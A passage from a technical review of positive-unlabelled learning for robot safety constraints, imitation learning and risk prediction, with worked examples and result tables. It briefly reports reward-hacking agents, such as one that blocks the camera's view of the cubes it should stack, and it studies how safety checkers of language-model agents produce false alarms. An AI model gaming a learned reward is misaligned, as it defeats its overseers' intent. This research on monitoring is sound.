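For the velocity test, Peng and Billard imagined a user who wants the robot to move more slowly than it can. The robot's hand can move at up to 0.58 m/s along each axis, but the hidden rule allows only 0.48 m/s along $x$ and 0.19 m/s along $z$. Over eight runs, PUCL reached an overlap of 0.87 ± 0.08, compared with 0.77 ± 0.26 for MECL. PUCL's unsafe rate was 3.47% ± 3.26%, compared with 28.1% ± 19.2% for MECL.

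The difference in overlap is only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Both overlap scores are also less impressive than they look, because the rule allows just 27% of the original range of velocities, and a classifier that forbade everything would score 0.73 if the test points covered that range evenly. The difference in unsafe rate, about 3.6 standard errors, is much stronger evidence in PUCL's favour.

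In the cheetah task, the hidden rule forbids positions at or below $x = -3$, and the classifier must learn this rule from 18 positions, angles and velocities. Of the four methods tested, PUCL had the highest overlap and the second-lowest unsafe rate.

A second set of 15 runs on the 3D task compared the two kinds of policy and gave the most informative results. Recall is the share of the truly forbidden space that the classifier marks as forbidden. Precision is the share of the space it marks as forbidden that is truly forbidden.

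| | Reinforcement learning | Dynamical system modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.42 ± 0.01 |
| Recall | 94.2% ± 4.5% | 99.9% ± 0.1% |
| Precision | 47.6% ± 10.0% | 42.1% ± 1.3% |
| Unsafe rate | 0.47% ± 0.82% | 0.15% ± 0.56% |
| Training time | 13.4 min | 4.7 min |

With reinforcement learning, PUCL found nearly all of the forbidden space, but more than half of the space it marked as forbidden was safe. The learned region was 1.98 times the size of the true one, calculated by dividing recall by precision. With dynamical system modulation, it was 2.37 times the true size.

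The unsafe rate does not measure this problem, because a robot that stays close to routes an expert has taken will rarely hit anything, however much free space it avoids. The extra caution did little harm in this task, since the demonstrated routes led to the goal. It would matter more if the robot later had to reach a point in safe space that the classifier marks as forbidden.

### The distance threshold as an assumed proportion

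Choosing $d_r$ in PUCL has a similar effect to setting π, although PUCL has no parameter by that name. In the wedge example, a point $x$ cm along the first half of the direct line is $0.555x$ cm from the demonstrated route, and the second half mirrors the first. The table shows which part of the line each threshold would select before the expansion step.

| Threshold | Part of the line selected | Share of line | Recall | Precision |
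|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 5.4–54.6 cm | 82% | 100% | 20% |
| 12 cm | 21.6–38.4 cm | 28% | 100% | 60% |
| 13.9 cm | 25–35 cm | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 cm | 27.0–33.0 cm | 10% | 59% | 100% |

Only a threshold of about 13.9 cm selects the obstacle exactly, because it selects the correct share of the line, one sixth. Nothing in the demonstrations or the policy's trajectories indicates that value. Peng and Billard describe $d_r$ as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region, and concede that choosing it can be tricky. In position space, it at least corresponds roughly to how far the demonstrators stayed from the obstacle, so someone who watched them could make a reasonable guess.

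The cheetah's threshold of 2.6 has no such meaning, because the distance combines metres, angles and velocities, each rescaled to the same spread. To set the threshold, Peng and Billard ran an unconstrained policy, guessed that about 80% of the states it visited were reliably infeasible, and chose the value that selected that share. This assumes that π is at most 0.20.

The 80% guess might be about right for a cheetah that runs backwards at a steady speed and covers 15 units, because it spends 80% of the run beyond $x = -3$. But an engineer has to know where the boundary is to work that out. If the cheetah covered only 6 units, half of its states would be forbidden, and selecting 80% of them would include at least three safe states for every five forbidden ones. For the wedge, the same guess gives a threshold of 3.3 cm, and 79% of the selected states would be safe.

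Distance in 18 dimensions is also a poor guide to a constraint that depends on only one of them. A safe state with an unusual combination of joint angles can be further from the demonstrations than a forbidden state in which the robot is running normally. Peng and Billard tried two other distance measures and got similar results "with appropriately selected distance thresholds", but both also weight every dimension equally.

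Tuning the threshold $d_r$ by experiment requires knowing the rule that the method is supposed to learn. Peng and Billard varied $d_r$ in the 3D task and report that performance depends on it relatively strongly, but they could measure this only because they knew where the simulated cylinders were. An engineer who doesn't know the rule cannot compute the overlap, and could find the unsafe rate only by letting the robot break the rule.

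### Safe states that no demonstrator visited

Suppose that every demonstrator passes a cup on the left, although passing it on the right is equally short and equally safe. A tie in reward is no evidence that the right-hand route is forbidden, but PUCL's filter accepts ties. If the right-hand route lies more than $d_r$ from the demonstrations, its states go into the forbidden set and stay there. If something later blocks the left side, the robot will have no permitted way past the cup.

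If neither the demonstrators nor the policy visited a state, it gets no label. The classifier still scores it, and the score depends on how the network happens to extend the boundary it learned from the visited states.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general problem with learning rules from a single task. If two rules differ only on states the expert never visits, the demonstrations fit both equally well. A learner whose policy explores widely then tends to forbid "all untaken rather than just unsafe" behaviour.

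Zhang and colleagues measured how severe this can be by testing one version of their system on recordings from less careful policies. This version had learned only to accept the demonstrated states and reject the imagined variations with higher reward. In one task, where a four-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, the learned rule allowed only 2.3% of the recorded transitions, while the hidden rule allowed 77.4%. In the other four tasks, the learned rule allowed between 0.9% and 15.1%, while the hidden rule allowed between 25.9% and 63.2%.

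In the speed-limit task, the same classifier had an AUC of 0.77, so it ranked states fairly well and mainly put the boundary in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues improved this by adding the mathematical conditions for an optimal route. Roughly, if a small change to the demonstrator's actions would have earned more reward, the rule must be what prevents it, and where no such change exists the rule need not be close by. With these conditions, the learned rule allowed 68.1% of transitions in the speed-limit task. In a task with a hopping robot it still allowed only 24.1%, when the true figure was 45.3%. (This system does not use PUCL's distance step, so the figures show how strong the tendency is without measuring it in PUCL.)

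Chou and colleagues avoid excess caution by marking a region as forbidden only when the demonstrations imply that it must be. They divide the space into cells and require at least one cell on each higher-reward trajectory to be forbidden. If the demonstrations show that all but one of the cells on a trajectory are safe, the remaining cell must be forbidden. In the wedge example, the demonstrator's route shows that the cells near the two ends of the direct line are safe, but not the cells between them. The method could conclude that the obstacle is somewhere in between, but it could not mark any particular cell with certainty. It errs by leaving real obstacles unmarked, which is more dangerous than excess caution if the robot treats unmarked space as free.

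Some of the extra states in a learned forbidden region can be justified. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an idealised learner recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, including those where it hasn't happened yet. A good driver never gets within two metres of a tree at high speed, so the learned rule forbids that state as well as the collision. Thomas and colleagues call these states irrecoverable, and a risk predictor should flag them. But they cannot explain much of the excess in Peng and Billard's 3D test. The simulated arm takes velocity commands and can stop almost at once, so very few states outside the obstacles are irrecoverable.

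The same result limits how far a learned rule can transfer. A heavier vehicle needs more room to stop, so a map learned from a light one would be too permissive for it. Peng and Billard reused a map of four cups with new starting points and goals, and the robot avoided the cups, but it was the same robot. EPFL's *Knowledge Transfer Between Robots* (2026), a project description from their laboratory, says that separating task rules, such as not dropping an object, from the limits of one robot's body is an open problem.

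More varied demonstrations would reduce the excess caution. Kim and colleagues combine demonstrations of several tasks that share a safety rule but have different rewards, so that together the experts visit more of the safe space. For problems with finitely many states and actions, their proof that the rule can be recovered exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the rule must restrict each policy. A small grid with 100 states and four actions would need 400 policies.

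*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes a more efficient approach, where the learner chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the rule. An engineer using PUCL could also keep a few demonstrations out of training, preferably ones with starts and goals that don't appear in the training set, and count how many of their states the classifier labels as forbidden. All of those states are known to be safe, so the count would measure excess caution without requiring any violations.

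## Separating success from failure in robot imitation

PU learning entered robot control in 2019, when Xu and Denil used it to tell whether a robot was succeeding at its task. In Safe Skill Planning, Zhang and Guo later followed their version of the PU loss. In most of this work the positive class is successful or expert behaviour, so π is the share of such behaviour in the unlabelled data. None of the labels concern danger, so a low score means that behaviour is unlike a success, which does not necessarily make it dangerous.

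### Treating the agent's attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which alternates between training a discriminator $D$ and an agent. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert from the agent, but it relies on irrelevant details of the scene once the agent begins to succeed. The agent learns from the reward $-\log(1-D(s))$, which grows as $D(s)$ approaches 1.

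The PU version keeps this reward formula but trains the discriminator with the non-negative PU loss, treating demonstrations as labelled successes and the agent's stored experience as unlabelled data.

The three simulated tasks were controlling a two-legged walker, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another with the same arm. Xu and Denil supplied 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. On the walker, all the methods came close to the expert. On lifting, the PU version also reached near-expert performance and learned faster than GAIL, even though GAIL had the same heavy data augmentation (random changes to the images that make memorising harder). On stacking, the PU version fell short of the best possible performance but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

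A check on the lifting task supports their explanation. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on, but accepted fewer and fewer of the ones Xu and Denil had held back. The PU discriminator kept accepting both groups. Both discriminators rejected held-back failures.

Xu and Denil chose π by search, using 0.25 for the walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. On lifting, low values made the discriminator classify everything as a failure, and high values made it classify everything as a success. They could see this because they had a set of known failures, which an engineer who needs PU learning may not have.

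They also point out that a fixed π is not strictly correct, because the share of successes in the agent's experience rises as it learns, and suggest a schedule or a running estimate as future work. At the end of training on the lifting task, the discriminator classified about half of the agent's experience as successful, in line with π = 0.5. This is weak evidence that half of it really was successful, because the PU loss pushes the share towards π.

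In a harder test, the objects around the banana had different shapes in the demonstrations and in the agent's environment, so a discriminator could tell the two apart by shape alone. The PU version still did better than GAIL. PU theory doesn't predict this, because the labelled successes no longer resemble the hidden ones. A more likely explanation is the floor in the loss, which limits how confidently the discriminator can separate the two sets.

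### Marking where a learned reward can be trusted

Xu and Denil's second use of PU learning addresses a different problem, which can arise when a network learns to predict people's ratings of recorded states and an agent trains on those predictions. The agent may find states unlike any of the rated ones, where the network wrongly predicts a high reward. In their tests, one agent learned to hold a walking pose without moving. Another dropped the banana while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and a third blocked the camera's view of the cubes it was supposed to stack.

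Here the positive class is "states where the predicted reward is reliable". The rated states are the labelled positives, and the agent's experience is unlabelled. If $\hat r(s)$ is the predicted reward, the agent receives

$$r(s) = \begin{cases}\hat r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This requires rewards that are never negative. Otherwise, an agent could escape a penalty by moving somewhere unfamiliar.

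On the lifting task, only agents trained with the PU mask did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On stacking, agents trained with a mask from an ordinary classifier, which treated all the agent's states as unreliable, did well at first but then got worse, while those trained with the PU mask reached optimal performance. The mask detects unfamiliar states, which is useful for safety, but whether a state is unfamiliar doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

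### Learning a reward from a fixed log

GAIL needs the robot to keep practising. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement with offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL). ORIL learns a reward by contrasting demonstrations with a log of mixed quality, then uses that reward to score every state in the log. An offline reinforcement learning method then trains a policy to copy a recorded action only if that action looks better than the policy's own choice. ORIL uses the PU loss without the floor, and limits overfitting by augmenting the data and training the reward on only half of the unlabelled runs.

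Żołna and colleagues tested several versions on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. For two of them, the table shows the average number of time steps, out of 400, at which the task was solved.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 181 ± 5 | 129 ± 7 |
| Copy all the data | 103 ± 2 | 210 ± 12 |
| ORIL without PU learning | 173 ± 13 | 232 ± 8 |
| ORIL | 214 ± 13 | 257 ± 7 |
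| Same policy training with true rewards | 312 ± 9 | 300 ± 3 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the PU loss, so they provide the comparison that Zhang and Guo's ablations lack. Both gaps are about four standard errors, although each figure comes from only three runs. An alternative remedy to PU learning stopped the reward model from telling demonstrations and other runs apart by their first ten observations. It scored 224 on Slide, but only 178 on Stack banana.

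The experiment favours PU learning in one respect, because Żołna and colleagues picked the demonstrations at random from the successful runs in the log. SCAR therefore held by construction, at least for whole runs. Demonstrations from a person would probably differ from the robot's own successes. They also defined success narrowly. For the arm, a run succeeded if the task was solved for at least half of its time steps. In a second group of tasks, mainly walking and balancing, a run succeeded if its total reward was in the top 20%.

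### Using the score as a weight

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, dropped the reinforcement learning step, which made ORIL more than seven times as slow to train as plain copying. Their method, discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), trains a policy to copy all the recorded actions but gives some more weight than others. The discriminator sees the state, the action and how likely the current policy is to choose that action. An unlabelled action with score $d$ gets the weight

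$$\frac{1}{1-d}, \qquad 0.1 \le d \le 0.9.$$

The limits on $d$ keep the weights between 1.1 and 10, so DWBC never discards an action entirely. Without these limits, the PU loss would again have no lower bound.

DWBC had the highest score on 27 of 36 data sets. One data set, for a hopping robot, contained a single labelled expert run, with nine more hidden among 1,000 runs of random actions. DWBC scored 86.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 24.2 for copying the labelled run alone. It scored only 3.4 on the equivalent data for the cheetah robot.

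In a variant for logs with gaps, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, use the non-negative PU loss to pick out runs that are almost certainly not the expert's, then train a second discriminator with those as negatives. Their method, TAILO, weights each action by the scores of the states that follow it, so that an action gets credit for leading to expert behaviour later. (They call the selected negatives "safe", meaning safe to treat as negatives. The robot's behaviour in those runs may be anything but safe.)

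### Values of π fixed by hand

These methods set π by hand, and readers can use the descriptions of the data to compare that value with the actual share of positives in the unlabelled set.

| Method and data | π used | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| ORIL, robot arm | 0.5 | 24% by the description, 31–58% by the number of demonstrations |
| ORIL, walking and balancing | 0.5 | about 18% of runs |
| DWBC, walking robots with random runs | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9% of runs |
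| DWBC, robot hand | 0.5 | 3–8% of runs |
| TAILO, main tests | 0.2 | 17% of time steps |

For the walking robots, DWBC's setting is 55 to 170 times the share of expert runs. The gap is smaller when measured in time steps if random runs end early because the robot falls. DWBC still worked well on most of these robots, and Yan and colleagues report that their results are not sensitive to π.

This is probably because an expert's running looks nothing like random movement. The ideal score is π divided by the true share, capped at 1, in regions that only the expert visits, and 0 in regions that only the other runs visit. If the two kinds of behaviour never overlap, every value of π at or above the true share gives the same ideal scores.

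Risk data rarely separate so cleanly, because near misses resemble ordinary operation. If π were 167 times too high, as it is when three of 1,003 runs are expert, every decision with a true risk above 0.6% would get a score of 1. The choice of π mattered a great deal in Xu and Denil's lifting results, which fits this account because successful and failed lifts probably share many states, such as the arm's approach to the banana.

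### Recognising one expert's runs

*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents PUBC, a method that does not use π. PUBC assumes that the runs with the highest rewards came from the best expert and takes the top 0.4% of a robot log as the first positives. It makes artificial negatives by pairing states with actions from other moments or with random actions. Several classifiers then score each whole run, and the runs above a dip in the distribution of scores become the positives for the next round. On one log from a robot lifting a cube, the first round found 200 of the 1,198 expert runs and the third found 1,195.

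The table shows how accurately PUBC and the two standard PU losses classified whole runs as the expert's or not.

| Data | Unbiased loss | Non-negative loss | PUBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, lifting | 82.5% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| Simulated robot, pushing | 94.3% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Real robot, lifting | 69.4% | 64.8% | 99.2% |
| Real robot, pushing | 88.7% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Ant, average of four data sets | 98.9% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
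| Humanoid, average of four data sets | 92.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Overall | 89.7% | 88.3% | 99.6% |

The comparison severely disadvantages the standard losses. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues set π to 0.4% for both, the size of the labelled set relative to the log, but by their own counts the expert produced about half of the lifting and pushing runs. With π at 0.004 instead of 0.5, the ideal score for a state that only the expert visits is 0.008, and the labelled positives add almost nothing to the loss. The standard losses also got PUBC's adaptive threshold, which can compensate for scores on the wrong scale but not for a network that has hardly learned from the positives. The table therefore shows that PUBC works very well on these data, but gives little evidence of how the standard losses would do with a sensible π.

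PUBC's accuracy also depends on classifying whole runs. When it classified single state-action pairs instead, accuracy on the real pushing data fell from 100% to 77.8%, and training collapsed on the real lifting data. A risk predictor has to classify single decisions, so the 99.6% figure doesn't apply to it.

### What later work kept

Later methods still treat data of unknown quality as a mixture, though their losses vary. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) reuses DWBC's PU objective, with π again set by hand. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses the roles, treating the agent's current behaviour as the labelled class and the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture, because some of them may be poor. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) still builds on discriminator-weighted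 cloning, but warns that the discriminator becomes biased when there is far more supplementary data than expert data.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shares instead of fixing them in advance. It models each demonstrator's data as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour, with a separate share for each demonstrator. A classifier learns to predict who produced each action, and the method alternates between updating the scores and updating the shares. The method needs demonstrators of different skill, plus a few expert answers to determine which of the two classes is optimal. Its guarantee of correct scores assumes that the estimated shares are correct, so the problem of identifying π remains.

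Other recent systems collect failures on purpose. *Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model on more than a million trajectories, including failed ones, and *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) gives every trajectory partial credit from 0 to 1. Both measure progress on the task, so dropping a knife could get the same label as dropping a sponge. *Dream2Reward* (2026) still learns only from successes, by predicting how the scene should change when a task is going well.

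### From failure to danger

Suppose a robot arm tries to pick up a banana, closes its gripper on empty air three times and runs out of time. A success classifier gives the attempt a low score because it looks unlike any successful demonstration, even though nobody was in danger.

Suppose the arm stacks two cubes in eight seconds but swings within a centimetre of a person's hand at full speed on the way. At 20 time steps per second, the run adds 160 states to the labelled successes, including the few beside the hand. The classifier then learns to give the states beside the hand high scores. PU learning allows for hidden positives in the unlabelled set, but it assumes that the labels in the positive set are correct.

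PUBC's tests measured an example of the first kind of error. Some of the data sets mix runs from two experts with similar rewards but different habits, and only one expert's runs count as positive. PUBC rejected the other expert's runs with an accuracy of 99.0% on Ant and 99.7% on Humanoid. Its designers intended this, because copying a mixture of two styles can interfere with learning a policy. Used as a risk predictor, though, PUBC would flag a good way of walking as risky.

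How much a success score reveals about danger depends on two further numbers. If $S$ is the probability that a run succeeds after a given decision, then

$$\text{risk} = S\,q_1 + (1-S)\,q_0,$$

where $q_1$ is the chance of a violation in a run that succeeds from there and $q_0$ the chance in one that fails. A low $S$ indicates danger only if $q_0$ is larger than $q_1$, and ranking decisions by $S$ gives the right order of risk if both numbers are the same for every decision.

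To measure violations, an engineer needs a record of them that is separate from the record of success, for example from contact or distance sensors. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test runs fail, and the sensors record collisions in 40 of the failures and 6 of the successes. An alarm that predicted failure perfectly would flag 40 of the 46 runs with collisions, but 360 of its 400 alarms would be for runs without one. If the sensors instead recorded collisions in 8 failures and 12 successes, the collision rate would be 2% in both groups, and the alarm would predict collisions no better than flagging 400 runs at random.

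Even a large difference between the two rates may come from the setting. For example, a crowded workspace could cause both more failures and more collisions, even if failure isn't a useful sign of danger within any one workspace. A system that chooses between actions needs the difference to hold when those actions start from the same state. An engineer can test this by restarting a simulator from that state and trying different actions.

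Some tasks justify the step. If a hopping robot fails only by falling, predicting failure is the same as predicting a violation. It also helps if the demonstrators discard every run in which the robot touched something it shouldn't have, although this wouldn't remove the near miss with the hand. Peng and Billard's reward filter gives them a further reason to suspect behaviour that differs from the demonstrations, but it wouldn't apply to the arm that misses the banana, because that arm earns less reward than the demonstrator.

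## When labelled examples are not a fair sample: alarms about language-model agents

Even labels that record danger directly can mislead a predictor if the labelled examples are not typical of their class. Most of the losses and estimators described so far assume that every positive is equally likely to be labelled (SCAR). Recorded violations tend to break this assumption because they over-represent failures that show up quickly. Safe demonstrations tend to break it too, since a careful demonstrator keeps well away from the edge of the safe region, so the borderline states, where a predictor would be most useful, rarely get a label.

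### How a kind of danger disappears

Let $e(x)$ be the chance that a positive example $x$ gets a label, and $c$ the average of that chance over all positives. Bekker and Davis show that the density of the labelled examples is then $e(x)/c$ times the density of the positives. Putting this into the formula for the ideal PU score gives

$$P(x) = \frac{e(x)}{c}\, r(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the true probability that $x$ is positive, and any score above 1 becomes 1. SCAR makes the fraction equal to 1 everywhere. Without SCAR, the score mixes how dangerous a decision is with how often such danger gets recorded.

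Suppose a delivery robot's log holds 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are unsafe, and 1,000 of the unsafe ones are labelled, so π and $c$ are both 0.10. The labelled decisions also stay in the unlabelled set, which keeps the two-sample formula valid. Late braking causes a crash at once, so it often gets a label. Setting off with an unbalanced load tips the robot over only minutes later, after the recording has stopped, so it never gets a label.

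| Decision | Number | Unsafe | Labelled | True risk | PU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking late | 10,000 | 5,000 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Turning tightly | 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Setting off with an unbalanced load | 1,250 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Everything else | 78,750 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most dangerous decision in the log gets the same score as the harmless ones. A planner choosing between a tight turn and an unbalanced load would choose the load, which is twice as risky. Raising π doesn't help, because it only multiplies a zero. More recordings of late braking don't help either. A real network might give the unbalanced load a higher score if it happened to resemble a labelled example, but nothing in the loss encourages this.

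When safe is the positive class, the same arithmetic gives a safety score of zero to safe states that no demonstrator visits. This leads to the kind of excessive caution seen with PUCL.

Some departures from SCAR do less damage. Bekker and Davis describe a case where positives that look more like negatives are less likely to be labelled. Suppose one decision has a risk of 0.8 and a label chance of 0.4, and another has a risk of 0.4 and a label chance of 0.1. Their chances of appearing among the labels are 0.32 and 0.04, so a twofold difference in risk looks eightfold, but the decisions are still ranked correctly. Recorded violations might fit this case if the most dangerous decisions also failed fastest. The unbalanced load is a problem because it is very dangerous but slow to fail.

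In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) work out how many labelled positives a learner needs when the labelling is biased. The number grows in proportion to $1/(w\varepsilon)$, where ε is the error rate the engineer will accept. Each kind of positive has a ratio, its share of the labels divided by its share of all positives, and $w$ is the lowest of these ratios. Tight turns make up 20% of the labels and 40% of the unsafe decisions, a ratio of 0.5, so they roughly double the number of labels needed. For the unbalanced load the ratio is zero, and no number of labels is enough. The proof assumes that some rule separates the classes perfectly, so the result is only a rough guide for this log.

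An engineer might hope to detect the problem from the data. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test with these steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to predict which examples have labels.
2. Take the labelled examples and add the highest-scoring unlabelled ones until the set is as large as π implies. Treat this set as all the positives.
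3. Hand out random labels within the set many times, and measure how far the labelled examples differ from the whole set by chance.
4. Reject SCAR if the real labels differ from the set by more than that.

In their experiments the test detected several kinds of uneven labelling. But it needs a value for π, and it can miss a kind of danger that has no labels. Such a danger gets the lowest scores in step 1, so it never enters the set in step 2. If the robot's only unsafe decisions were late braking and unbalanced loads, and only late braking was labelled, the test would compare late braking with late braking and probably find nothing wrong.

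### Looking for false alarms among flagged runs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Some developers use an automatic checker to examine the record of each run, and a person then reviews the runs flagged as unsafe. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses PU learning to sort the flagged runs so that reviewers see the probable false alarms first.

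Safe runs are the positive class. In each test, the labelled positives are 40 known-safe runs that the checker did not flag, and the unlabelled set is a mix of safe and unsafe runs that it did flag. SCAR fails by construction because only unflagged runs are labelled, so $e(x)$, in the notation above, is zero for every safe run the method is trying to find. A PU classifier could separate the two sets by learning what the checker flags, and would then repeat the checker's mistakes.

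Those mistakes were common. Across four combinations of checker and benchmark, 239 of 510 flags were false, and the share in each combination ranged from 39.4% to 57.9%. These percentages depend heavily on the runs being checked. In a larger test on another benchmark, the false share was 8.8% for one checker, compared with 45.4% in the main tests, and 26.1% for another, compared with 57.9%.

Yan and colleagues also calculated, without using any safety labels for the flagged runs, that between 1.0% and 2.4% of the flagged set resembles the safe references. They don't present this as an estimate of the share of false alarms, and it would be too low by a factor of 22 to 45 if used as one. Like the estimators of π, it misses hidden positives that look different from the labelled ones, as most of them do here.

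The method is meant to narrow this gap. It first trains a classifier to distinguish the safe references from the flagged runs, so the learned boundary reflects what gets flagged rather than what is unsafe. It then moves each reference to the nearest point on that boundary, as a guess at what a safe run would look like if the checker had been about to flag it. Training contrasts the flagged runs with a blend of each original reference and its moved version, giving the moved version less weight when it is far from the original.

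Ordinary training would also push the scores of all flagged runs below those of the references. Yan and colleagues weaken this push for runs that could plausibly be false alarms. For example, a run with a protection weight of 0.8 counts a fifth as much in this part of the loss as an unprotected run. The protection weights must add up to the number of flagged runs multiplied by the 1.0% to 2.4% given above, rounded up.

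For the four test sets, that total protects the equivalent of nine runs, but there are 239 false alarms, so most of them still get pushed down nearly as hard as genuine ones. Average precision stayed between 0.615 and 0.644 when Yan and colleagues varied the total from half to eight times its usual value. But even the largest setting protected at most 19% of a set, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at the true share.

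Models trained from different random starting points ranked the flagged runs differently, and the remaining steps address this. The method trains three models, takes the median rank of each run, and trains a final model to reproduce the resulting order. It then adjusts the order using groups of similar references and relations between the flagged runs.

The table gives the average precision and the number of false alarms reviewers find when they check the top 5% of each queue, 27 runs in all. Average precision would be 1 if every false alarm were ranked above every genuine alarm. With a random order, it would be about 0.49, and reviewers would find about 12.6 false alarms.

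| Method | Average precision | False alarms in 27 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's own score | 0.534 | 12.0 |
| Non-negative PU loss | 0.534 | 12.7 |
| One-class classifier | 0.577 | 14.0 |
| Second language model as judge | 0.578 | 18.0 |
| PULDA, the strongest PU baseline | 0.592 | 17.0 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.644 | 22.7 |

The full method scored 0.6444, 5.27 to 16.98 percentage points above the eight PU baselines. It also identified 33.3% more false alarms than PULDA did. The standard non-negative loss did no better on average precision than the checker's own score. The one-class classifier, which draws a boundary around the 40 references and ignores the unlabelled runs, beat six of the eight PU methods. When the labelled positives are this unrepresentative, unlabelled data can apparently do more harm than good unless the method allows for the mismatch.

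It is less clear how much of the gain comes from correcting the mismatch. When Yan and colleagues added the components one at a time, average precision rose from 0.584 to 0.604 with the adapted references and protection weights, to 0.619 with the combined rankings, and to 0.644 with the final adjustment. The first step, which was aimed most directly at the biased labels, therefore accounted for only about a third of the improvement, though adding the components in a different order might have changed that share.

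The larger benchmark had 4,054 flags, of which 638 were false. The method found 94 false alarms in the top 5% of its ranking, compared with 66 for PULDA. That is a clear improvement, but the top 5% contains about 200 runs, so dismissing them all unread would have discarded more than 100 genuine alarms. Yan and colleagues stress that a high rank does not establish that a run is safe, and they leave the checker's decisions in force.

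### Modelling the chance of a label

A more general remedy is the selected-at-random (SAR) approach, which estimates $e(x)$ from the recorded features and gives each labelled example a weight of $1/e(x)$ as a positive. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) also includes each labelled example as a negative, with a weight of $1 - 1/e(x)$, which is below zero.

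In the robot's log, $e(x)$ is 0.05 for tight turns. Each labelled turn therefore gets a weight of 20 as an unsafe example, so the 200 labelled turns stand for all 4,000. Each also gets a weight of −19 as a safe example, which cancels the penalty from the 19 hidden turns that the loss treats as safe. The loss is unbiased if $e(x)$ is correct.

If the engineer uses an estimate $\hat e(x)$, the error that each positive adds to the loss is proportional to

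$$1 - \frac{e(x)}{\hat e(x)}.$$

An estimate twice the true value gives a factor of 0.5, and an estimate half the true value gives −1, so underestimates cause larger errors. When the true chance is zero, the factor is 1 whatever the estimate, and the loss still treats those positives as negatives. Weighting can therefore correct the scores for tight turns but not for the unbalanced load, which has no labelled examples to weight. It can't solve the problem of the flagged runs either. Yan and colleagues tried SAR-EM, a method of this type, and it scored only 0.541.

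Estimating $e(x)$ is difficult because the data reveal only a product:

$$\Pr(\text{labelled} \mid x) = e(x)\,\Pr(\text{positive} \mid x).$$

In the example, 8% of late-braking decisions have labels. This could mean that half are unsafe and 16% of those have labels, or that all are unsafe and 8% have labels. Bekker and colleagues address this ambiguity by assuming that the chance of a label depends on fewer features than the class does. Suppose a robot has a good contact sensor on its front bumper and a poor one at the back. The chance of recording a collision then depends only on the direction of travel, while the risk also depends on speed and distance. The engineer can split the log by direction and treat each part as a SCAR problem, though each part still needs an assumption such as irreducibility to determine its π.

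Splitting stops working when there are many features or continuous ones. Bekker and colleagues therefore train a class model $f$ and a labelling model $e$ together. At each round, an unlabelled example gets the probability

$$\frac{f(x)\,(1-e(x))}{1-f(x)\,e(x)}$$

of being positive, and both models then retrain with these probabilities as weights. They tested this on eight data sets with artificial features that controlled the labelling. Knowing which features those were, the method ranked examples significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR. But the label chances ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so no kind of positive was entirely missing.

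Treating all unlabelled examples as negative sometimes beat the SCAR methods too. Bekker and colleagues explain that a SCAR method is designed to classify the right share of examples as positive. If it labels the wrong region as positive, it produces false alarms as well as missed positives, while the naive approach mainly misses positives. A robot using a SCAR method could therefore avoid harmless actions and still fail to detect dangerous ones.

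Another way to separate the two factors is to assume that both are logistic functions with different parameters. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) show in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that the parameters are then identifiable. Swapping the two functions leaves their product unchanged, so an engineer would still have to know which one is the risk. The logistic form can also misrepresent the risk, because a robot can fall by leaning too far either way, but a logistic function of its tilt rises in only one direction.

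Outside information can help more directly. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives the label chance $e(x)$ as the probability of a label divided by the probability of the positive class. If simulator tests showed that half of the late-braking decisions were unsafe, their 0.08 probability of a label would give a label chance of 0.08/0.5 = 0.16.

Modelling the labels can also reduce accuracy when SCAR does hold. In a comparison by Teisseyre and colleagues, a method that assumes SCAR reached 81.0% accuracy on a sample of CIFAR-10, compared with 71.8% for one that estimates $e(x)$. The SCAR method was more accurate on most of the data sets.

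### Requiring only that the negative class stay fixed

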